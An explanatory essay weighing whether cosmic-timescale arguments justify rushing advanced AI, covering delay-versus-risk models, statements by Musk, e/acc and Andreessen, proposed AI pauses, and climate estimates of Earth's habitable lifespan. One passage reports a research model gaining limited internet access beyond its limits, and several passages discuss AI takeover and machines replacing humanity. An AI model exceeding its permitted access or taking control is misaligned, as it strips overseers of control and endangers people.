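# Cosmic-timescale arguments for advanced AI and whether they justify speed

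## The three arguments and what would make them reasons to hurry

Cosmic-timescale arguments for advanced AI hold that humanity needs advanced AI to survive or flourish over spans far longer than recorded history. "Advanced AI" here means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work; some writers prefer "superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. Three such arguments recur. The first starts from the Sun's slow heating of the Earth, the second from the unused stars and galaxies, and the third from the possibility that technological and economic progress will slow down.

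All three arguments bear on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Advanced AI might remove some of that risk, but it might also cause such a catastrophe, so the timing matters as well as the goal.

### The arguments laid out

The argument from the Sun runs as follows.

1. The Sun is growing brighter and will at some point, the habitability limit, end complex life on Earth.
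2. Humanity can outlast that point only by moving elsewhere or by controlling how much sunlight reaches the planet.
3. People cannot do either without advanced AI.
4. So, to survive in the long run, humanity must build advanced AI before the habitability limit.

The argument depends mostly on line 3, which claims that there are things people could never manage, even with an enormous amount of time to try. Even if that is true, the conclusion sets only a very loose deadline, because any year that leaves enough time for the work would meet it.

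The argument from wasted resources has a different structure.

1. Stars burn and distant galaxies drift out of reach whether or not anyone makes use of them.
2. A sufficiently advanced civilisation could turn those resources into vast numbers of worthwhile lives.
3. Advanced AI would let that civilisation start sooner.
4. So every year without advanced AI costs something of great value.

This loss is usually called astronomical waste, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, which described it in order to argue for safety over speed. *Astronomical waste*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, points out that writers have since often used the phrase for the loss from never expanding into space, for instance because an asteroid has killed everyone. The possibility of that loss is a reason for care, and only the loss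 from expanding late is a reason for speed.

The argument from stagnation, a long halt or near-halt in progress, goes like this.

1. Progress depends on research, and the supply of researchers, or what each of them finds, may give out.
2. A civilisation that stalls cannot build what would make it lastingly safe and prosperous.
3. Advanced AI could do the research in people's place.
4. So without advanced AI humanity may stay stuck.

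A darker version of the argument adds that progress would stall at a dangerous time. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) sets out the idea of a "time of perils": technology has raised the risk of existential catastrophe, and civilisation is now passing through the one period in which it will either secure stability or perish. If progress stopped during this period, civilisation would keep the means to destroy itself and never acquire the protection it needs. But the paper also lists AI, alongside nuclear weapons and biotechnology, among the technologies that have raised the risk, which weakens the case for rushing to AI as the way out.

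### "Ever", "soon" and "don't slow down"

Three conclusions are easy to confuse: that humanity should build advanced AI at some point, that it should do so soon, and that nobody should slow the work down. People hold almost every combination of these views.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they propose a treaty with no end date. Yet Bostrom (2026) observes in a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay, so they can accept the whole argument from the Sun and still support the ban.

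An argument can show that humanity should deploy advanced AI at some point without showing that it should do so soon. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on when to switch on a dangerous but protective system, includes a short proof of this kind. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction never falls below some fixed level above zero while humanity goes without the system. Then waiting forever makes extinction certain, and even a gamble with very poor odds is better. So humanity should deploy the system at some time "no matter how dangerous the system is". But in the same model, humanity should wait as long as the system's safety improves proportionally faster than the outside danger reduces the chance of survival. The argument from stagnation needs the same distinction. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) separates the claim that progress is better than stasis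 from the claim that progress is better when it comes earlier, and finds that doubts about the second don't undermine the first.

*Soon* and *don't slow down* are also different claims, though the gap between them is narrower. A delay here means that advanced AI arrives later than it otherwise would. Someone who wants it within a few decades may welcome two extra years of testing, and Bostrom's 2026 paper, which makes a case for speed, often favours a short pause just before full deployment. Others oppose slowing down because they expect a rival to catch up or governments to mishandle the pause, and have no view on whether AI should come in five years or fifty.

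### Four ways a loss can depend on time

With a *distant deadline*, waiting does no harm as long as enough time remains to finish the work. A tenant whose lease ends in ten years and who needs three months to find another flat loses nothing by putting off the search for a year. How long the tenant can wait depends on the slack, which is the time left minus the time the job takes, and a tenant unsure how long the search will take should leave a margin. The argument from the Sun has this form, and the job includes both building advanced AI and doing whatever the AI is supposed to help with.

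With a *running loss*, each year of waiting loses a fixed share of the total. A landlord who will own a flat for thirty years loses one month's rent out of 360 for every month it stands empty. That may be a painful sum, but it is less than 0.3 percent of the thirty-year total. The argument from wasted resources describes a loss of this kind, which can be enormous in absolute terms but tiny relative to the whole.

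The philosopher Toby Ord works out the general case in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws humanity's future as a curve of value per year over time, so that the area under the curve is the total value. A delay shifts the curve to the right. If the end date stays fixed, humanity loses some time at the final level of value and gains the same amount of time at today's level. If most of the curve is a high plateau, a one-year delay therefore loses roughly one year's share of the total. Doubling the length of the future halves that share, so a year's delay matters proportionally less the longer humanity can expect to last, though talk of cosmic stakes might lead one to expect the opposite.

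That calculation depends on the fixed end date. If the landlord's thirty years had begun only when the first tenant moved in, the empty month would have cost her no rent. Similarly, if humanity's own inventions bring about its end, delaying them also delays the end. Forethought compares hurrying in such a case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the good songs sooner but hears one song fewer. The Sun burning out is the standard example of an end date that progress does not move.

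A *repeated hazard* carries a new chance of ruin each year. Bostrom gives the example of a patient with severe heart disease. The risk of a fatal attack is small on any given day, but it is easy to underrate how much it adds up over time. Surgery could kill the patient at once or give them many more years, and a more skilful surgeon may become available if they wait. The economist Li Gan (2026) calculates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year. The total is slightly below 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if the patient has survived the months before it.

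Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks, also called transition risks. A state risk comes from remaining in some condition, and it grows with the time spent there. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and as the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Here, the state risk is the background hazard, h, which is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe while advanced AI is absent. The step risk is p, the one-off chance that building advanced AI causes such a catastrophe. Only the part of h that advanced AI would remove is a reason to hurry, because a danger that would continue unchanged afterwards has no bearing on when to build it.

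A *closing window* is a chance that may not come back. Gan compares pacing AI development to a climb under a safety rule and a weather window, where the window is a country's lead over its closest rival. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose estimates Gan uses, thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped its most advanced work. Losing that lead would affect who builds advanced AI, and perhaps how carefully, more than whether anyone ever builds it. The argument from stagnation would need to show that a civilisation that fails to build advanced AI while its research is still going well loses the ability to build it later.

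Repeated hazards and closing windows can easily create urgency on a human timescale, because the share of the future they put at risk does not shrink as the future gets longer. A 1 percent chance of ruin this year reduces the expected future by 1 percent, whatever its size. A distant deadline causes no loss this year. A running loss from delay alone would reach 1 percent a year only if humanity could expect just about a century of future.

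### Weighing delay against safety

Whether extra safety is worth the delay depends on whose welfare counts. On the impersonal view, the welfare of all possible future people counts, so the worst thing about extinction is the loss of all the lives that would have come later. On the person-affecting view, we should consider only the welfare of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Extinction is then terrible for those it kills, but the absence of later generations wrongs nobody.

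On the impersonal view, a delay is worth it roughly when

r > c × D

where D is the length of the delay in years and r is the amount by which the delay lowers the transition risk. If two years of extra work bring p down from 10 percent to 8, then r is 2 percentage points. The yearly cost of delay, c, is the share of the future's total value lost by arriving one year later.

The rule comes from comparing the expected value of building now with that of building after a delay. If a future that goes well has value V, building now yields (1 − p) × V. Delaying raises the chance of a good future but slightly reduces its value, so it yields (1 − p + r) × (1 − cD) × V. For small losses, delaying is better when r exceeds (1 − p) × cD. Since 1 − p is never more than 1, a delay that passes the simpler test also passes this one. The factor 1 − p matters when p is high. Ord gives the example of a survival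 chance that rises from 80 to 81 percent, which multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, an increase of 1.25 percent rather than 1 percent.

For example, the landlord's flat might have bad wiring, with a 6 percent chance of starting a fire soon after a tenant moves in and destroying the uninsured building. An electrician could reduce that chance to 2 percent but needs two months. Measured in months, c is 1/360 and D is 2, so the delay costs about 0.6 percent of the flat's lifetime earnings. The 4-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth roughly seven times as much. The same repair would still be worthwhile if it took 14 months.

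Now suppose she also faces a repeated hazard. In each winter month that the flat stands unheated, there is a 1 percent chance (h) that burst pipes wreck the building, which a tenant would prevent by keeping the heating on. Each month of waiting now costs c + h, so the test becomes r > (c + h) × D. The two-month repair still passes, costing about 2.6 percent and gaining 4 percent, but the longest delay worth accepting drops from 14 months to three. Almost all of her reason to hurry now comes from the risk of burst pipes rather than the lost rent.

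*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a version of the test that leaves out the running loss. This version favors delaying superintelligence if another year of safety research lowers the risk from AI by more than the other existential risks grow in that year, and speeding it up if the reduction is smaller than that growth. The paper puts the yearly safety gain at about 1 percentage point, a guess it calls very uncertain. The figure assumes that the risk would have been 50 percent if superintelligence had arrived in 2022, and that steady progress would remove that risk in about fifty years.

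If we make the same comparison on the person-affecting view, the main loss from a year's delay is the deaths that year of people whom advanced AI might have saved. That loss can be large in a single year, however long humanity lasts.

The value of r is the hardest in the test to estimate. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, as Gan notes, and it may provide none. Slowing down by itself only spreads the same advances over more months. If nobody uses those months to make the transition safer, r is zero, and if a more reckless developer takes the lead in the meantime, r is negative. In either case, even a very small c makes the delay a mistake.

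## What advocates of speed and of delay have said

Several well-known people in technology connect AI with humanity's survival or expansion in space. Most of them do not claim that this requires AI by a particular date, and those who want AI soon usually give other reasons.

Quotations can show that people make an argument, but not how common it is or whether those people would act differently if they stopped believing it. Some of the statements below come from documents that companies or movements wrote to attract investors or recruits, where grand language about the stars carries no penalty.

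### Musk on consciousness, the Sun and AI

In February 2026, SpaceX, the rocket company Elon Musk runs, bought xAI, the AI company he founded. In the memo announcing the purchase, Musk wrote that the companies were "scaling to make a sentient sun", which would understand the universe and carry consciousness to the stars (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*).

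The memo connects AI with settling space mostly through money. Musk argued that AI needs more electricity than Earth can supply, so companies should put data centres in orbit and run them on sunlight. Building those would "fund and enable" bases on the Moon, a civilisation on Mars and expansion beyond. He called a million such satellites a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the full power of its star, in a passage quoted by Telecompetitor. AI's role in this plan is to provide revenue, and another source of enough money would work as well. Musk also gave no reason to think that the settlements would fail if the revenue came a decade later. He urged speed because of the power supply. He thought Earth would run short "even in the near term" and that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two or three years.

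Musk gave a similar talk to xAI's staff soon after the merger. Gizmodo's *‘We’ll Find the Remnants of Ancient Alien Civilizations’* has a transcript of the last part. He told them that using even a millionth of the Sun's energy would give civilisation roughly a million times what it uses now, and that people can only get that energy by leaving Earth. He described orbital data centres, then factories on the Moon and a "mass driver", a catapult that would shoot AI satellites into deep space. This comes close to the argument from wasted resources because it appeals to unused sunlight, but Musk didn't count that sunlight as a loss that grows every year. He said the merger would "accelerate" humanity's future but set no deadline, and he finished with the excitement of exploring and perhaps finding the ruins of alien civilisations.

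Musk's best-known image comes from the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. He said that life and consciousness might exist only on Earth, and pictured a "tiny candle in a vast darkness" that "could easily go out". A candle that might go out at any moment faces a repeated hazard, which can create real urgency. But according to the World Economic Forum transcript, Musk concluded that life should become multi-planetary, so that consciousness would survive a disaster on Earth. He raised AI a few sentences later for a different reason, as the only way he could see to give everyone a very high standard of living, and added that "we need to be very careful with AI".

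The rarity of life doesn't favour speed over care. If humans are the only intelligent species, their extinction would be a greater loss whether an asteroid or a badly built AI caused it, so rarity raises the stakes of both delay and haste.

Musk has also used the Sun's future to argue for settling Mars. In an interview broadcast on Fox News on 5 May 2025, he said that the Sun would eventually destroy all life on Earth, so "we do at some point need to be a multi-planet civilization" (Carnahan, 2025, *Elon Musk shares vision of Mars as 'life insurance' for humanity*). Protothema's *Elon Musk says humans must leave Earth* (2020) reports that he gave the same warning that year. The premise supports "at some point", but it doesn't establish how soon. Benzinga's headline *Elon Musk Says Earth Only Has 10% Of Its Life Left* attributes a rough figure to him. For a planet about 4.5 billion years old,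 that would leave about 500 million years.

To turn this into an argument for AI, Musk would have to add that people can't settle Mars without AI. He would count a Mars city as a success if it kept growing after supply ships from Earth stopped coming, but in the remarks Carnahan reports, he never argues that only advanced AI could build one. The scientist James Lovelock did connect the heating of the Earth directly with AI.

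SpaceX used stronger language in the documents for its 2026 share offering, writing that confining humanity to one planet "carries existential risk with a probability of one" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX’s IPO Documents*, 2026). Over unlimited time, even a steady risk of one in ten million a year adds up to certainty. How soon to act depends on the yearly risk, which SpaceX's sentence doesn't give.

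*Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal* (2026) explains that, under the terms in the same papers, Musk receives a billion restricted shares only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a permanent Mars colony of a million people. He has to stay in his job until then, but there is no other time limit, so the company wrote its mission into a contract without setting a deadline.

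Musk came closest to connecting AI with cosmic survival in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Elon Musk*. Patel asked why a dangerous AI wouldn't simply follow people to Mars. Musk replied that he wasn't sure AI was the main risk he worried about, and that most intelligence in the future would be AI anyway. He said the aim should be to "maximize the probable light cone of consciousness and intelligence". A light cone is the region that a signal travelling at the speed of light can reach, so he seems to mean how much of space and time conscious minds will occupy. He also expected most of the galaxy's colonisers to be robots.

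This does supply a link, because on this view AI does the settling itself and a galaxy full of minds needs AI. But it only supports building AI at some point. The word "probable" even counts against haste, because anyone maximising the expected spread of consciousness has to include the chance of losing everything, and a delay that lowered that chance could easily be worth it.

The case for waiting depends partly on whether AI replacing humanity would count as losing everything. Someone who regards AI minds as full heirs to humanity sees less to fear from an AI takeover, and so less reason to wait. Musk called himself "very pro-human" and wanted people "along for the ride", but he also doubted that humans could stay in charge of far more intelligent machines.

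Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, raised an earlier version of Patel's question in 2012. *The 12-year quest behind the SpaceX-xAI merger* (Buntz, 2026) retells the story from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. When Musk explained his plan for Mars as a backup, Hassabis answered that it would work only if superintelligent machines didn't come along. A Mars colony would protect people from an asteroid, but it offers little protection against a hostile AI that can build rockets.

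Musk mostly cites competition as his reason for building AI now. Buntz reports that in December 2025 Musk said he couldn't stop AI and could only choose whether to watch or take part. He expected xAI and Google to compete for first place, followed by a contest with China. If he is right that nobody can stop AI, his reason for taking part concerns who builds it and how, which makes it a closing-window argument. In July 2025 he gave a more personal reason, saying that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." This reason does imply a deadline within a few decades, but it has nothing to do with the survival of consciousness.

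It is hard to tell how much the cosmic mission had to do with the merger. Buntz points out that xAI was losing roughly a billion dollars a month, a figure Musk disputes, and that joining SpaceX gave it a route to public investors as well as a grander story to tell them. The historian Rebecca Charbonneau, quoted by Rogelberg (2026) in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*, is more critical, arguing that people in technology use this "survivalist mindset" to justify "technological escalation at any cost". Musk doesn't make this argument explicitly, since he never claims that a slower pace of AI would endanger survival. Charbonneau may still be right about the effect on listeners, who can infer that claim themselves.

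### Accelerationists and the stars

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to speed up technological progress, especially in AI. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, introduced it in May 2022. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out the reasoning behind it in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022).

They argue from thermodynamics that matter that is good at capturing energy tends to persist and copy itself, and infer that the universe favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy. Most of that energy lies beyond the solar system. To reach it, they write, intelligence "will have to be transduced to non-biological substrates", meaning that minds will have to run on machines. They conclude that working to bring this about sooner is one of the best ways to help civilisation grow.

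*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* contains a cosmic premise, a link to AI and a conclusion about speed. The step from the link to the conclusion is weak. If spreading to the stars requires machine minds, humanity must build them before it spreads, but that could be in 2030 or in 2300. The closest the paper comes to giving a reason for 2030 is a warning that holding civilisation in "a static equilibrium is a recipe for catastrophic failure". Even if that is true, the alternative to accelerating is usually slower progress rather than a static equilibrium.

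The physics doesn't help with timing either. If thermodynamics makes expanding civilisations overwhelmingly likely, they will appear whether or not anyone hurries. If it doesn't, following the post's "will of the universe" is just a chosen goal. A commenter under the post objects to the goal itself, imagining a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

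The paper's conclusion probably depends most on its view of machines replacing humans. It states "no particular allegiance" to biological life and predicts that competition will favour conscious machines over unconscious ones. Many people would call the replacement of humanity by machines an existential catastrophe, but on this view it might be a success. The transition risk then looks small, and even a slight loss from delay is enough to justify speed. Readers who care whether humans survive can accept every claim about energy and the stars and still reject the conclusion.

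Some advocates of speed also argue that markets find uses for new technology better than regulators, who can't observe enough of a complex society to steer it. This is an argument against central control of AI, and its strength doesn't depend on whether humanity ever leaves Earth.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes his own case for speed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he puts Beff Jezos and bayeslord at the top of a list of "patron saints". He writes that technology's ultimate mission is "to advance life both on Earth and in the stars", and he imagines 50 billion people on Earth and more on other planets. He also warns of stagnation, a worry that the investor Peter Thiel connects with AI as well. Andreessen holds that societies "grow or die", and that a society that stops growing faces infighting, collapse and "ultimately death". He argues that populations are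 shrinking in developed countries and natural resources are limited, so technology is the only source of growth that can last forever.

These premises support indefinite progress in technology generally. Andreessen gives different reasons for developing AI quickly. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" because AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, and he calls letting such deaths happen "a form of murder". He adds that democracies that fall behind technologically lose to autocratic rivals. Both reasons concern human timescales, and neither depends on expansion into space. Bostrom's 2026 paper develops the first much more carefully.

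Andreessen names "existential risk" as one of the slogans of a "demoralization campaign" against technology, and he doesn't estimate how many people a badly handled transition to advanced AI might kill. If we count the deaths that delay causes but none of those it might prevent, the comparison will always favor speed.

The argument from wasted resources also appears as a direct call to build AI at once, though only second-hand. A 2024 forum post about charitable donations reports that some people argue the reachable universe is shrinking rapidly, so humanity needs AI as soon as possible even if the risk is high. This version argues from a loss that grows each year to a conclusion about timing, neither of which appears in Musk's statements. Its strength depends on how much is lost each year. The post describes that amount as far too small to support the argument, which it rejects with 95 percent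 confidence.

### How long the proposed delays would last

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's abilities were advancing too fast for work on the risks to keep up. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Musk backed Amodei's call, so he evidently doesn't think the fragility of consciousness rules out slowing down.

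Amodei does not oppose speed in itself. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He also worries that authoritarian states might build AI first. Like Andreessen, he judges the harm of delay by its effect on people alive now and by the ground lost to rivals, but he weighs that harm against the danger.

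Amodei made the proposal concrete in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, faster and faster. He wants the law to make companies wait before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Anthropic has started with a shorter wait of its own, and Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company has also postponed the initial training of its next model.

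Other proposals differ in what would stop and for how long. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it halted work on its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does.

| Who | What stops or waits | How long |
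|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic, voluntarily | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |
| Anthropic, voluntarily | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Amodei's proposed law | Use of each new frontier model in its developer's AI research | 60 to 90 days per model |
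| Open letter of March 2023, which Musk signed | AI development | Six months |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Automated AI development | A request for tools to slow it, rather than for a set period |
| AI Futures Project | AI research and development, if possible by international agreement | Many years |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Advanced AI worldwide, by treaty | No end date |

Requiring a wait for each new model can delay superintelligence by less than the combined length of the waits. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested Amodei's proposal using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37 days. The total delay is surprisingly small because researchers keep working during each wait with the previous model,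 which is only slightly worse. The 126-day delay is about a third of a year, while Amodei had suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. One signer, Ball, says in a comment quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most of the signers he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". This would be a slowdown relative to a future of explosive progress, but an acceleration from the present.

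Critics who want longer delays doubt that such measures would make AI development safe enough. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to slowing down to 50. After reading Amodei's second essay, Häggström, who thinks the driver should stop, changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

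Lifland objects because he doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI helping them. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years. The United States' lead over China isn't that long, so he wants to pause as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. Both men worry about a rival catching up. They disagree about how much a short delay can improve safety and whether an agreement is possible, and neither question depends on cosmic timescales.

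A delay of 126 days would use up less than a billionth of Musk's rough figure of 500 million years, and a treaty that lasted fifty years would use up one ten-millionth.

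## Climate models: how long the Sun leaves Earth habitable

Musk's rough figure of 500 million years is near the low end of published climate estimates. Most recent estimates put the habitability limit between 1 and 1.9 billion years from now. Astronomers broadly agree on how fast the Sun will brighten, so the spread comes mainly from disagreements about rocks and plants.

### Why a brighter Sun threatens plants

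The Sun shines because its core fuses hydrogen into helium. As helium builds up, the core becomes denser and contracts, which speeds up the fusion, so the Sun slowly brightens. It gave off 20 to 30 percent less light when the solar system was young, as Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) explain in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*. For the future they use a standard formula:

S/S₀ = 1 / (1 − 0.38 × t / 4.55)

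Here S/S₀ is the strength of sunlight compared with today's, and t is the time from now in billions of years. Sunlight will be about 9 percent stronger in one billion years and 20 percent stronger in two. Over the next century it will grow by less than a millionth of one percent.

Earth has a natural thermostat, the carbonate-silicate cycle, which offsets slow warming.

1. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, which traps heat.
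2. The gas dissolves in rain, and the rain reacts with silicate rocks. Geologists call this weathering.
3. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where living things build them into shells of calcium carbonate.
4. The shells sink, and the movement of the Earth's plates drags them down into the mantle.
5. Heat and pressure turn the carbonate back into silicate rock, which frees the carbon dioxide for volcanoes to release again.

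As the Sun brightens and the climate warms, weathering speeds up and removes more carbon dioxide from the air, which weakens the greenhouse effect and cools the planet. This cycle takes roughly half a million years to adjust, which is fast compared with the Sun's brightening.

Plants need carbon dioxide to grow, and the air now holds more than 400 parts per million (ppm) of it. Most plants use a form of photosynthesis called C3, and the older studies assumed that these plants die out below about 150 ppm. A minority, including maize and sugar cane, use the C4 form, which concentrates carbon dioxide inside the leaf and works down to 10 ppm or less.

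Plants could therefore die out in two ways, depending on how strongly weathering responds to heat. If the response is strong, temperatures stay mild but plants starve for lack of carbon dioxide. Haqq-Misra and Wolf calculate that holding the global average at today's 15°C would require carbon dioxide to fall to about 135 ppm in half a billion years and 6 ppm in 1.5 billion. If the response is weak, carbon dioxide stays plentiful and plants overheat. With carbon dioxide fixed at 400 ppm, the average temperature reaches 36°C in 1.5 billion years and 75°C in two billion.

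### How the estimates grew

In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield used a very simple climate model to estimate that the biosphere would last another 100 million years, treating the loss of C3 plants as its end. Ten years later Ken Caldeira and James Kasting pointed out that C4 plants could survive at much lower levels of carbon dioxide, and estimated 900 million years. Most later estimates have been close to a billion years.

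*Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) roughly doubled that estimate. Earlier studies had mostly assumed that 10 to 20 degrees of warming would make weathering about 2.7 times faster. Newer data suggest that it takes 30 to 40 degrees, so weathering removes less carbon dioxide as the planet warms. Plants also speed up weathering by making the soil more acidic. When plants begin to decline, weathering slows and carbon dioxide can recover for a time. Under these assumptions, plants avoid carbon dioxide starvation and die of heat after 1.6 to 1.86 billion years.

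The higher figure assumes that some plants can live at 65°C, above the usual cutoff of 50°C. The evidence is that a grass from geothermal ground stayed healthy through weeks of ten-hour daily exposures at 65°C, but only when its roots hosted a fungus carrying a particular virus. One plant's tolerance is weak evidence for the fate of whole ecosystems. Across all the weathering assumptions that Graham and colleagues tried, the estimates range from 0.5 to 1.86 billion years.

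*Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) examines two processes that this work had left out. If seafloor weathering responds strongly to heat, plants die out about 300 million years sooner, from lack of carbon dioxide instead of overheating. Random swings in volcanic activity could matter more. When added to that less favourable case, mild swings killed the plants within 800 million years in under 1 percent of runs, while the largest swings did so in 84 percent. The largest swings are doubtful because they often shut volcanoes down almost completely. But intermediate swings, which matched reconstructions of the past fairly well, also killed the plants early in a sizable share of runs, so the title may be a little too strong.

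Haqq-Misra and Wolf ran a three-dimensional climate model that simulates clouds, winds and ice across the globe. Simpler models, which treat the planet as a single point or a line from pole to pole, tend to exaggerate how much a brighter Sun would warm it. With a strong thermostat, C4 plants last 1.35 billion years. Cacti and some water plants might survive down to 1 ppm of carbon dioxide, which would extend plant life to 1.84 billion years, though the researchers call that threshold tentative. With a weak thermostat, heat kills most land plants after 1.68 billion years and the last of them after 1.87 billion.

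People also need oxygen. For *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, Ozaki and Reinhard (2021) ran a model of the climate and the chemistry of air, sea and rock about 400,000 times, starting each run 600 million years ago. They continued the 4,787 runs that produced something like today's Earth into the future. On average, oxygen stayed above 1 percent of its present level for another 1.08 billion years. Raising the threshold to 10 percent made little difference because oxygen collapsed so quickly. Its loss may set the limit of habitability for animals, but the model assumed a fairly strong climate thermostat, and a weaker one might postpone the collapse.

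| Study | What ends | Method | Time left (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelock and Whitfield, 1982 | C3 plants, from lack of carbon dioxide | Global-average climate model, 150 ppm cutoff | 100 million |
| Caldeira and Kasting, 1992 | C4 plants, from lack of carbon dioxide | Improved global-average model, 10 ppm cutoff | 0.9 billion |
| Ozaki and Reinhard, 2021 | Oxygen-rich air | 4,787 runs of a combined climate and chemistry model | 1.08 billion, give or take 0.14 billion |
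| Graham and colleagues, 2024 | Land plants, from heat | Global-average model with newer weathering data | Up to 1.86 billion |
| Zhu and colleagues, December 2025 | Land plants, from heat or lack of carbon dioxide | The 2024 model plus seafloor weathering and random volcanic activity | About 1.5 billion with strong seafloor weathering, up to 1.86 billion with weak |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026 | Plants, from lack of carbon dioxide or from heat | 29 runs of a three-dimensional climate model | 1.35 to 1.84 billion (starvation), 1.68 to 1.87 billion (heat) |

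These studies are less independent than they appear in the table. Many used the 1992 climate model or a close relative, so their agreement on about a billion years partly reflects a shared starting point. The three-dimensional model was developed separately, but its 29 runs are snapshots along two extreme paths, with no simulated carbon cycle connecting them. Haqq-Misra and Wolf present their results as a maximum rather than a best guess. The biology is also uncertain. *White Paper on Phototrophic Biosignatures* (2026) notes that the estimates rely on the carbon dioxide limits of familiar plants, and calls for work on other ways of capturing carbon. Hardier plants could also evolve over a billion years.

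The loss of the oceans is a separate and probably later event. In a hot enough climate, water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere, where sunlight splits it and the hydrogen escapes into space. One group using a three-dimensional model expects this to make Earth uninhabitable in about 2.1 billion years. In another group's model, a runaway greenhouse, in which evaporation and warming reinforce each other, starts after only 1.1 billion years. If that is right, the oceans could disappear before the plants starve. Some microbes might survive near the poles and on high ground for 2.8 billion years.

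The Sun will become a red giant later still, about 5 billion years from now. By then it will have used up the hydrogen in its core, and it will swell until it probably swallows the Earth. Any complex life still on the planet would need help to survive billions of years before this date, which people often give for the end of the world.

Between 1982 and 2026, the longest estimate grew by more than 1.7 billion years. Choosing 65°C rather than 50°C as the heat limit for plants changes the estimate by 190 million years, nearly four million times the length of a fifty-year pause in AI development. This uncertainty doesn't justify hurrying, because even Lovelock and Whitfield's estimate of 100 million years is several hundred times as long as our species has existed.

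### Lovelock's case for peace with the machines

In his later book *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock predicts that today's AI systems will give rise to "cyborgs", his term for fully artificial beings that design and build themselves and become far more intelligent than people. He argues in an extract published by Nautilus, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), that we have no need to fear them.

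His reasoning starts from Gaia, his name for the Earth and its living things as one system that regulates its own climate. In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, he puts the limit for any life on an ocean planet at an average temperature of 47°C. Beyond that, he expects the planet to move towards conditions like those on Venus, which even machines couldn't endure. The machines would therefore want the Earth to stay cool. Since plants and other organisms help keep it cool, he thinks the machines would at first need the living world, humans included, and would have no reason to go to war with it.

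This is mainly an argument that the transition risk, p, is low. A low p would weaken the case for waiting, but it wouldn't show that waiting has any downside.

It also has a serious gap. Reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, Meehan Crist objects that machines may not need humans to control the climate. Forests and plankton take up carbon dioxide without our help, so machines could look after them and dispose of us. Machines that could build a sunshade might not need the forests either.

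The Sun's heating may also be too distant to give the machines much reason to keep the peace in the meantime. On the hotter of Haqq-Misra and Wolf's two paths, the average temperature takes more than 1.6 billion years to reach 47°C. Lovelock expected the machines to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, which would make that wait feel like 16 trillion years. He told Corey Powell, in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, that they "may not worry" about something so distant.

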